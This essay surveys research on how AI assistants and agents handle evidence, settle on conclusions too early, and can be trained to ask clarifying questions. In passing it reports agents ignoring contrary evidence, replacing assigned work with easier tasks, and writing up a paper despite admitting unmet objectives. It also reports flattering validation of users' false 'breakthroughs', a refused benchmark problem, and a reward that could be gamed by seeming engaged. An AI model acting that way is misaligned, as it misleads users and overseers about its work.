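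*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) gives advice to people in his position. They have typically had a long conversation with an assistant about a field in which they have never published, such as physics or mathematics, and the assistant may have assured them that they aren't crazy. The quickest check is to give a document describing the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation turned off. The post recommends asking for a critical assessment without revealing whose idea it is, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give the answer. It also warns against taking the criticism back to the original assistant, which may explain it away.

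A fresh chat is an easy way to get a more independent opinion, though not a fully independent one, since different models learn from much of the same text and can share mistakes. The next check is better because no model's opinion decides the result. The user turns the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly registers its predictions, and runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. In eggsyntax's recommended order, the user writes up the idea as briefly as possible and asks scientists for comments only after running the experiment.

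Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that a lot of good science doesn't work this way, since researchers also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, and find simpler explanations for existing results. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that people who had been fooled would treat any exception as applying to them. That worry seems right for an audience in which real advances are very rare. Where they are more common, a blanket warning discourages more people whose ideas are sound.

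### When the breakthrough is real

Such people exist, and so do real discoveries by AI. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs that settled major open problems, so nobody can dismiss an announced breakthrough just because it came from a language model. The cases may differ so much because they belong in different rows of the table. A strong system working on a well-defined problem might be in the 1-in-10 rows, while a late-night conversation about the nature of numbers is probably below the 1-in-1,000 rows. But even a 25 percent chance is too low to publish on, so the announcement still needs to be checked.

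In mathematics that check can be almost mechanical. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The author's confidence has no effect on the result. Suppose the program accepted 99 percent of real proofs and, very pessimistically, 1 in 1,000 of the others. If an announced idea had a 0.3 percent chance of being real before the check, it would have about a 75 percent chance after the program accepted it. In practice the bigger risk is that the formal statement differs from the claim people care about, so a mathematician still has to read the definitions and the theorem, though not necessarily every line of the proof.

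Brooks's theory could not have been entered into the program as it stood, because nobody can formalise ChatGPT's proposal that numbers can "emerge" over time without first saying what it means. But his claim about encryption was easy to test. A friend could have encrypted a short message with standard software, kept the key, and asked him to decrypt it.

### How agents handle evidence

Answering most research questions requires gathering evidence and revising conclusions that the evidence contradicts, because there is no proof to verify or message to decrypt. Several recent studies have examined how well agents do this.

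For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) built test environments in eight areas of science. In one, an agent has to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents, watching for colour changes and running flame tests, with a limited amount of sample. In another, it works out the structure of a molecule from its spectra. Some others mostly require following a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

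To study the reasoning as well as the answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and then draw links between them. If no link led from a piece of evidence to a later judgement or hypothesis, the agent had ignored it. If no link led from a hypothesis to a test, it was an untested claim. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of the runs and made an untested claim in 53 percent. They revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in 26 percent. (Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the number of labelled runs as 619, the paper's appendix as 626.)

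In one clear failure, an agent proposed that a molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real measurement showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, attributing the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

The headline figures probably overstate how common such failures are. An agent that overlooks 5 percent of its observations has a 64 percent chance of overlooking at least one in a run with 20 observations. The labelling method also leans towards finding ignored evidence. The labelling model processed 20 messages at a time under instructions to omit any uncertain link, and each missing link can make evidence look unused. Experts reviewed 25 runs and agreed with about 96 percent of the labels, but they seem to have checked only existing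 labels and links, which wouldn't reveal missing ones.

An untested claim can still have supporting evidence, although Science News describes these claims as having none. In one of the paper's examples, an agent inferred parts of a molecule from one spectrum and went straight on to mass spectrometry, as many chemists would.

The rates for each model, as percentages of runs, help to show which kind of closure is involved.

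| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Committed to a hypothesis without testing it first | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |

(The appendix's text gives very different figures for some of these, such as 4 percent for Claude's revisions, but the averages of the table are close to the paper's headline results.)

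Of the three models, Claude ignored evidence and revised its beliefs most often. It used its tools more than the others, so it had more evidence to overlook or learn from. All three models committed to an untested hypothesis fairly rarely. The study therefore gives more support to the claim that agents use evidence badly than to the claim that they settle on an answer too soon.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested how much earlier reasoning matters by replaying steps from a previous run before the agent took over. In the ion and molecule tasks, replaying a couple of early steps from a successful run didn't help, while replaying nearly all of a failed run cut the success rate to 12 percent or less. The researchers conclude that mistaken reasoning strongly anchors the agent. That may well be true, but in the ion task, the replay also carried out the failed run's experiments, which could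 have used up sample the agent needed to recover from the mistakes.

A more recent test, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), avoids the labelling problem by changing the data. It gave agents the same biological questions with the relevant evidence intact, removed or reversed. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the order of the cells and genes, altered the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing but usually kept their answers, and Claude agents still received 77 percent of the benchmark's credit. The answer often stayed the same even when the evidence was reversed.

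Each set had at most 18 tasks, and an agent that knows some biology may have good reasons to keep its answer when the data are missing. Keeping the answer when the data support a different one is harder to defend. That looks like "freezing", the tendency to hold on to a conclusion, and it happened with no human user to please.

In longer projects, agents can also recognise a problem and carry on. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents on open scientific problems and found that they treated limited checks as proof of meeting broader requirements, and replaced the assigned work with something easier. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives but still wrote the paper.

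### Choosing experiments when there is a score

These failures seem hard to reconcile with *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments, so programming skill matters less. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI models.

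Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline. To compare two attempts, the researchers take the final score of the weaker one and ask how quickly the stronger one reached it. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the baseline, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and at about a thirtieth of the cost. (It refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone made almost no difference.)

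Newer models also settle for their first solution less often. Older ones such as o1 often only adjusted the settings of whatever worked first. GPT-5's solution still improved after 30 of the 40 hours in only 21 percent of its runs, compared with 43 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

The age of the models explains part of the contrast. Ríos-García and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and by Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The studies also use different standards. Jaffe and Sherburn compare results with what people achieved, while Ríos-García and colleagues compare reasoning with an ideal of scientific method. They did not have chemists attempt the same tasks, and chemists might also leave many claims untested.

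But the score probably matters most. In TasteVal, every experiment that produces a working solution gets a score. A researcher who wrongly believes in an idea sees the score fall or stay flat, and can abandon the idea without working out why it was wrong. An agent identifying ions gets a colour or a precipitate and has to decide for itself what that means for its hypothesis.

Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this by hiding the scores on four of the problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the comparison with them is unfair to the models. Still, both drops are what one would expect if seeing the scores helped the models correct mistaken beliefs.

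The transcripts support the same conclusion. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later discounted any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for a real one. This is a small-scale version of announcing a breakthrough too early. A model can make this mistake often and still win on efficiency if the next score soon corrects it.

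These habits may be easier to change than the laboratory study suggests. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began writing down numerical predictions in advance and listing the results that would make it stop an experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

The biochemist with the frozen enzyme samples can measure how fast the dye breaks down, but she has no score that rises as her explanation gets closer to the truth.

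### Narrowing the range of ideas

An assistant could also affect research by suggesting the same few ideas to everyone, even if each suggestion is reasonable. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 submitted solutions with the published literature to look for novelty. The model found no component that was new to the field in any of them, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Most of the stronger solutions combined known components.

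The human experts weren't much more original. About 20 percent of their solutions followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined known components, 8 percent changed a component, and none introduced a new one. So on short, well-defined problems, this measure gives little reason to think models are less inventive than people. It also can't detect narrowing, because it puts a hundred solutions that combine known parts in the same category whether they all combine them in the same way or in a hundred different ways.

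Preference training could cause narrowing through the same arithmetic by which it turns a slight preference for answers into a strong habit. Suppose that, before this training, an assistant is equally likely to lead with clumping, a different batch or a fresher dye when someone describes the biochemist's result. Raters prefer clumping to either alternative 55 percent of the time because it is the most familiar explanation. With the same drift penalty as before (β = 0.1), the trained assistant leads with clumping 79 percent of the time and with each alternative about 11 percent of the time.

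This might be harmless for one user, and could even help if clumping is the most likely cause. But among 100 laboratories with the same puzzle, the number that hear about the batch first falls from 33 to 11. If the batch is the cause, the field may take longer to find out. The calculation depends on the assumptions that raters favour familiar explanations and that users tend to pursue whichever comes first, and both need evidence. Users can also avoid the problem by asking for several explanations at once.

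There is evidence that science narrows when scientists adopt AI, but it covers a much broader set of tools than AI assistants. It comes from a 2026 paper in Nature by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Ríos-García and colleagues cite. Machine learning could narrow science simply because it works best in areas with a lot of data, so the finding is weak evidence about raters or about how assistants end conversations.

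### Effects on the people involved

Experiments have measured how readily people accept what an assistant tells them, but Zhou and colleagues used trivia questions and Zheng and colleagues used everyday decisions, not research problems that the participants knew well. Ríos-García and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper titled *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Lower persistence would matter in research, where finding a second or third explanation takes more effort than finding the first, but any kind of help could cause it, including help from an assistant that never declares anything settled.

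Evidence about the effects of announced breakthroughs comes mainly from users' accounts and their chat logs. Brooks skipped meals, neglected his work and bought a subscription, and he later described feeling deeply betrayed. The logs record what he and the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had praised his curiosity and told him that the mathematics didn't work. The link that Moore and colleagues reported between grand claims and longer conversations has the same limitation. The claims may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in an idea may have drawn out more of the claims.

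The biochemist is in a much better position than Brooks, because she is an expert and clumping is a plausible explanation. Suppose she gave it a 40 percent chance before the assistant called it "the key insight". If the assistant says this about 90 percent of correct explanations and 30 percent of wrong ones, the chance rises to 67 percent. If it says this about whatever explanation it offers first, the chance stays at 40 percent. In either case, the alternatives are likely enough to be worth a day's testing. She could split one batch in half, freeze one half overnight, keep the other in the fridge, and measure both the next day with the same dye. If the frozen half isn't faster, she has no reason to look for clumps. If it is still about a fifth faster, she can set aside the batch and the dye as explanations, and check whether the enzyme was clumped before it went into the freezer.

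## Training and prompting assistants to keep a question open

Attempts to make assistants ask more and settle less also test explanations for why they settle too early. If researchers change one part of the training and the assistant starts asking questions, that part can control the behaviour. It need not have caused the habit, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The causal argument depends on which signal each remedy changes and what it leaves unchanged.

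### Rewarding what a reply leads to

Double-turn labels count one further exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to several. To score a reply, their system simulates how the conversation might continue. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a particular goal, and the two models talk for a few more turns. The system samples several such continuations and averages the results. For a reply m to the conversation so far, h, with goal g and simulated continuation f, the reward is

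MR(m | h, g) = average over f of R(h, m, f | g)

Here R scores the whole conversation:

R = task score - min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity score

The task score compares the final product with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The middle term is a penalty for long conversations, weighted by λ and capped at 1. The interactivity score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

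Suppose an immediate answer leads to a correct result in one of three simulated continuations, with a length penalty of 0.4 and an interactivity score of 0.5. Its reward is 0.33 - 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.43. A clarifying question leads to a correct result in two of three, with a penalty of 0.3 and an interactivity score of 0.8, so its reward is 1.17. Of the difference of about 0.73, 0.3 comes from the judge's impression of engagement, so an assistant could also raise its reward by seeming interested.

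Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, on three kinds of task. In the writing task, the simulated user wants a document like an existing article from the website Medium. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and the trained version that Wu and colleagues used for their main results.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | Trained |
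|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: percentage passing tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Hard maths: percentage correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity on documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The reported 18.5 percent average gain in task performance is relative to the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points, and the trained model still failed most of the code and maths problems. Interactivity improved far more, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded a similar score.

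The most useful experiment for the causal argument varied only the number of simulated future turns counted in the reward. On the writing task, Wu and colleagues trained versions of the model with zero, one, two or three simulated turns, using the same mixture of scores. Counting future turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction, at least for this model and task. The experiment doesn't recreate the training that produced the habit, though, and no human rated the replies.

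One coding example comes close to illustrating the rater explanation. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote a complete function that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, while the trained model asked about the user's preferences. A language model that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the complete function. Both replies scored zero on the task, because the function was wrong and the question contained no function. With two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher.

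Wu and colleagues also tested the three assistants with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent. About 57 percent of its users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, against 39 percent for the original. The prompted assistant took slightly longer than the original, and one user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". This is encouraging evidence from open-ended work with real people, but the writers rated their own documents, and people can enjoy answering questions without getting better results, as Zheng and colleagues found with faulty recommendations.

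### What a simulated user can stand for

CollabLLM's simulated user is a language model told to role-play. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much that choice matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant with the same method and judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a role-playing model, and another was trained on messages that real people wrote to OpenAI's models.

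In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 percent of comparisons against the untrained one, no better than chance. Under the same rating method, the assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1 percent. The null result doesn't directly contradict CollabLLM's higher satisfaction, because participants picked the better of two replies at every turn, which may undervalue questions, and the two studies used different rewards and models.

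Role-played users can also make training look more successful than it was. Suh and colleagues had judges score the assistants in conversations with both simulated users. The assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user, but only 72.9 with the realistic one. The assistant trained with the realistic user scored 88.7 with the role-playing user and 82.5 with the realistic one.

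On a benchmark built from real conversations, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference in maths or coding, but it made a 12.9 percentage point difference in creative writing, the largest of any area. So a role-played user is a reasonable substitute for a real one who only has to supply missing facts for a problem with a right answer, but a poor substitute when the user's reactions shape the work.

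*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on practical tasks and found the simulated users too cooperative, too uniform in style and too positive in their feedback. They rarely got frustrated or left things ambiguous, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More detailed instructions can help. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers maths tutoring and document writing, gave simulated users profiles of people's knowledge and writing style, which raised the correlation between their ratings of assistants and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. That may be good enough for ranking assistants, but the profiles don't make a simulated user capable of having a new idea halfway through a conversation.

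### Asking for what is missing

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, rewarded questions more directly, by counting the hidden details they uncovered. They took complete requests from a commercial assistant and removed information. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knew the full request and revealed a hidden detail only when a question matched it.

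The reward for a question has two parts:

reward = average final score after the question + α × details revealed

The reward has two parts. The first is a final score for how well the answer covers what the user wanted without unsupported additions, minus a penalty for each turn. The second counts only the details revealed by the next reply, up to a cap. Another language model, with access to the hidden details, writes several candidate questions for each point in a conversation. The assistant learns to imitate these questions, with more weight on those that receive higher rewards than the others.

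Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to 1.6 percent of requests with an unclear aim and 2.0 percent of requests that also lacked details. Imitating the best simulated conversations, without comparing one question with another, raised these rates to 82.0 and 85.6 percent, and the full training raised them to 88.4 and 91.2 percent. Supervised examples alone can therefore change this habit almost completely, so a shortage of questions in the original examples is a serious alternative to the rater explanation.

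Rewarding only the next reply also produced most of the improvement. Without the first part of the reward, the model's answers to the vaguest requests scored 0.60 for coverage, compared with 0.67 with both parts and 0.38 before training.

The trained model's answers improved even on complete requests, which left it nothing to ask. Coverage on these requests rose from 0.58 to 0.74, although the model asked questions in only about 5 percent of cases. Coverage rose by about as much on requests with an unclear aim, from 0.49 to 0.64. The training seems to have also taught the model to follow stated requirements more closely, so better questions can't explain all of the improvement.

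The habit of asking also carried over only partly to other tasks. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that includes ambiguous ones, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on about 16 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 1 percent. Gemma3-27B, trained the same way, reached 34 percent. These rates are far below the roughly nine in ten vague requests that drew a clarifying question, which suggests that answering early is not one general habit.

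### Waiting for the facts and dropping rejected ideas

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had a model teach itself, using the gap between its scores on tasks given whole and tasks given in pieces. They first trained it on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing facts, then answers once it has them all. Next they ran two copies of the model on the same problem. For the snowball problem, the "teacher" would see all five pieces in one list, while the "student" would receive them over several turns, with its own replies in between. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities for each token of the final answer match the teacher's.

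On maths problems given in pieces, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.7 to 71.7 percent, matching the 71.5 percent it had originally scored with everything in one message. Phi-4, a larger model, improved from 61.2 to 82.4 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for a single message. The five models tested reached between 92 and 100 percent of their single-message scores, but the smallest model's score fell by 7.6 points when the facts came in one list.

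The models evidently already had the ability, so the failure lay in how they handled the conversation. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of waiting, without the second stage, brought it only to 55.6 percent, recovering about two-fifths of the loss. Models trained only on those examples also tended to keep waiting after they had everything they needed, so this gain doesn't measure how much of the loss early answers caused.

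Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted this method for users who propose a change and then accept or reject it. In one problem, a chef buys four bags of onions for a total of $300. The user suggests changing the number to two bags, then drops the idea, so the answer should still be $300. If the user accepts the change, the answer should be $150. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 55.4 percent on tasks that arrived in pieces and 47.4 percent when the user also proposed and rejected a change. The rejected idea showed up in about 60 percent of the new errors.

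In one training method, the teacher sees only the requirements still in force, while the student sees the whole conversation, including abandoned suggestions. Average accuracy for four models rose from 40.3 to 51.1 percent, though the breakdown is less favorable.

| What the user did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the task in pieces | 46.1 | 59.4 |
| Also asked questions about a detail | 42.7 | 55.6 |
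| Also proposed a change and accepted it | 41.0 | 50.9 |
| Also proposed a change and rejected it | 31.5 | 38.6 |

Every score improved with training, but a rejected proposal lowered scores by about 15 points before training and 21 afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rejected changes remain hard for the models, which got better at conversation in general but were still poor at ignoring ideas the user had turned down. This is a serious problem for exploration, where people raise many ideas and discard most of them.

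### The price in needless questions

A model that always asks clarifying questions would do well on vague requests but annoy users whose requests are already clear, so each remedy also needs testing on clear requests.

| Study | What the training rewards | Unwanted asking or waiting, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The outcome of a simulated conversation | Asked about 10% → 28% of clear questions |
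| Zhang, Bao and colleagues | Details uncovered and a well-matched answer | Asked about 2% → 5% of complete requests |
| Chen, Wu and Leskovec | The answer the model gives to the full task | Never answered in 22% → 3% of conversations (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | The answer the model gives to the requirements in force | Not reported |

On a question-answering test it hadn't trained on, CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original model. It also asked for needless clarification on about 18 points more of the clear questions. If failing to ask and asking needlessly are equally bad, the training helps only when more than a third of questions are ambiguous. Herlihy and colleagues roughly estimate that 23 percent of requests lack critical facts. At that rate, the trained model would make the wrong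 choice about whether to ask 32 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the original. Failing to ask would have to be about 1.7 times as bad as asking needlessly for the training to be worthwhile.

A wrong guess can waste far more time than a short question. The rate of vague requests varies, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues found that over half of 5,000 requests to one commercial assistant lacked critical information. They recommend adjusting how often an assistant asks clarifying questions to suit each application, which their reward settings allow.

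### What developers ask for in writing

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Claude should also consider the user's deeper goals and respect their right to make their own decisions. An assistant that followed this advice would have little reason to declare the biochemist's question closed after one reply.

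The constitution is equally firm in rejecting overly cautious, "hedge-everything" help, and it treats being unhelpful as a real downside. It also explains why Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. It suggests that a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule to always ask a question first might backfire in a similar way. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists being calibrated among the constitution's standards of honesty.

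*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, reproduces headings from an earlier version of the Model Spec, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty". Both are guidelines, meaning defaults that users and developers can override. The October 2025 version also mentions expressing uncertainty as a way to limit the harm from an assistant's mistakes.

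Both companies admit to falling short of these aims. Anthropic warns in its document that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company's models follow the Spec significantly better than its best earlier system did, with "significant room for growth". We can't tell from an overall score like this whether models ask questions when they should.

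GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 1.6 percent of the vague requests from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that had an unclear aim, and 10.8 percent of those that also lacked details. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 8.8 and 8.4 percent. These rates look very low given the written guidance, but they don't prove that the models ignored it. A reply that states its assumptions, or offers three words for "happy", follows the guidance but still counts as an answer in this test.

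### Instructions and branches

Users can't retrain an assistant, but they can tell it to wait before answering. Chen, Wu and Leskovec tried telling models not to answer until the user had stated every value needed. Phi-4's score rose from 61.2 to 67.9 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 44.7 to 31.3 percent. When Llama 3.1 8B had to judge before each reply whether it knew enough to answer, its score fell to 4.4 percent, presumably because it almost never decided that it knew enough.

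Newer models follow such instructions more readily, but they are not necessarily better at judging when to ask. With a prompt that encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B responded with a question to 38 to 47 percent of the vague requests and 43 percent of the complete ones. The prompt made it more likely to ask in general, much as the medical safety prompt made Grok 3 less likely to answer in general.

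All these prompts concern missing information. The biochemist might do better to describe her purpose: "Keep clumping, the batch and the dye as possibilities until I rule one out, and tell me what would distinguish them." An instruction like that is easy to try, but it might stop working in a long conversation, since asking models to track several interpretations backfired in Lin and colleagues' tests.

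Another approach is to keep the alternatives in separate conversations. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a tool the two built for programmers, which borrows from version control, the software that tracks changes to code. A user can save the conversation at a checkpoint, start separate copies (branches) from there, switch between them, and insert chosen messages from one branch into another. For example, a programmer who wants to speed up a Python program can explore rewriting part of it in Rust, reject the idea, and carry back only a useful tip about reading files.

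They tested the tool on 30 scripted programming scenarios with GPT-4. Each began with a problem, such as a slow database, then made three detours into other subjects before returning to the original problem. With the detours on separate branches, GPT-4 received 13 messages before its final answer instead of 31. A separate GPT-4 session rated the answers 8.67 out of 10 on average, against 8.46 for a single long conversation. Use of the relevant context improved most, from 7.37 to 7.87, and accuracy barely changed.

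The benefit is small, and the test favoured the tool. The detours had little to do with the final question (one compared two web frameworks in a conversation about a slow database), so leaving them out could hardly hurt. The test involved no people and never moved a message from one branch to another. Moving messages between branches may be the hard part of real exploration, because what someone learns about one possibility often bears on the others.

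The tool could still suit the biochemist well. She could save the conversation after describing her results and open a branch for each explanation. In the branch about the dye, the assistant would never have called clumping "the key insight", so it would have no early verdict to defend. Branching doesn't rely on the assistant's ability to ignore rejected ideas, which training has improved only modestly. Liu and colleagues' mediator also cleans up the conversation before the assistant answers, but another model decides what to keep. With branching, the user has to notice when a conversation is worth splitting and remember what each branch contains.

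### Exploration with nothing hidden to recover

Each of the four training methods scores the assistant against something fixed in advance: an existing article, a list of hidden details, or the correct answer to a task. CollabLLM's writing task looks the most like exploration, but the simulated user already has the finished article as a goal. If the assistant suggested a better angle and the user took it, the document would resemble the article less and the score would fall. Zhang, Bao and colleagues recognise this problem in their own test, noting that people choosing a product may discover or change their preferences along the way, while the simulated user's preferences stay the same.

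The people who wrote with CollabLLM had no reference article, so their experience is better evidence about exploration. One praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another liked that it helped them focus on one part of the story at a time, and a user of the original model disliked that it "kept coming up with different options". Some of these writers apparently wanted help narrowing their options. We can't tell from users' satisfaction whether an assistant narrowed the options too soon, because users have no reason to miss good ideas they never heard about.

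No remedy has yet been shown to make an assistant keep plausible options open in a conversation without a right answer, or drop them at the right time. An assistant trained to uncover hidden details might well ask the biochemist whether both sets of samples came from one batch. If she says yes, it should stop considering the batch but keep considering the dye. But she may be overlooking an explanation that neither of them has mentioned, and no simulated user in these studies could have rewarded the assistant for thinking of it.
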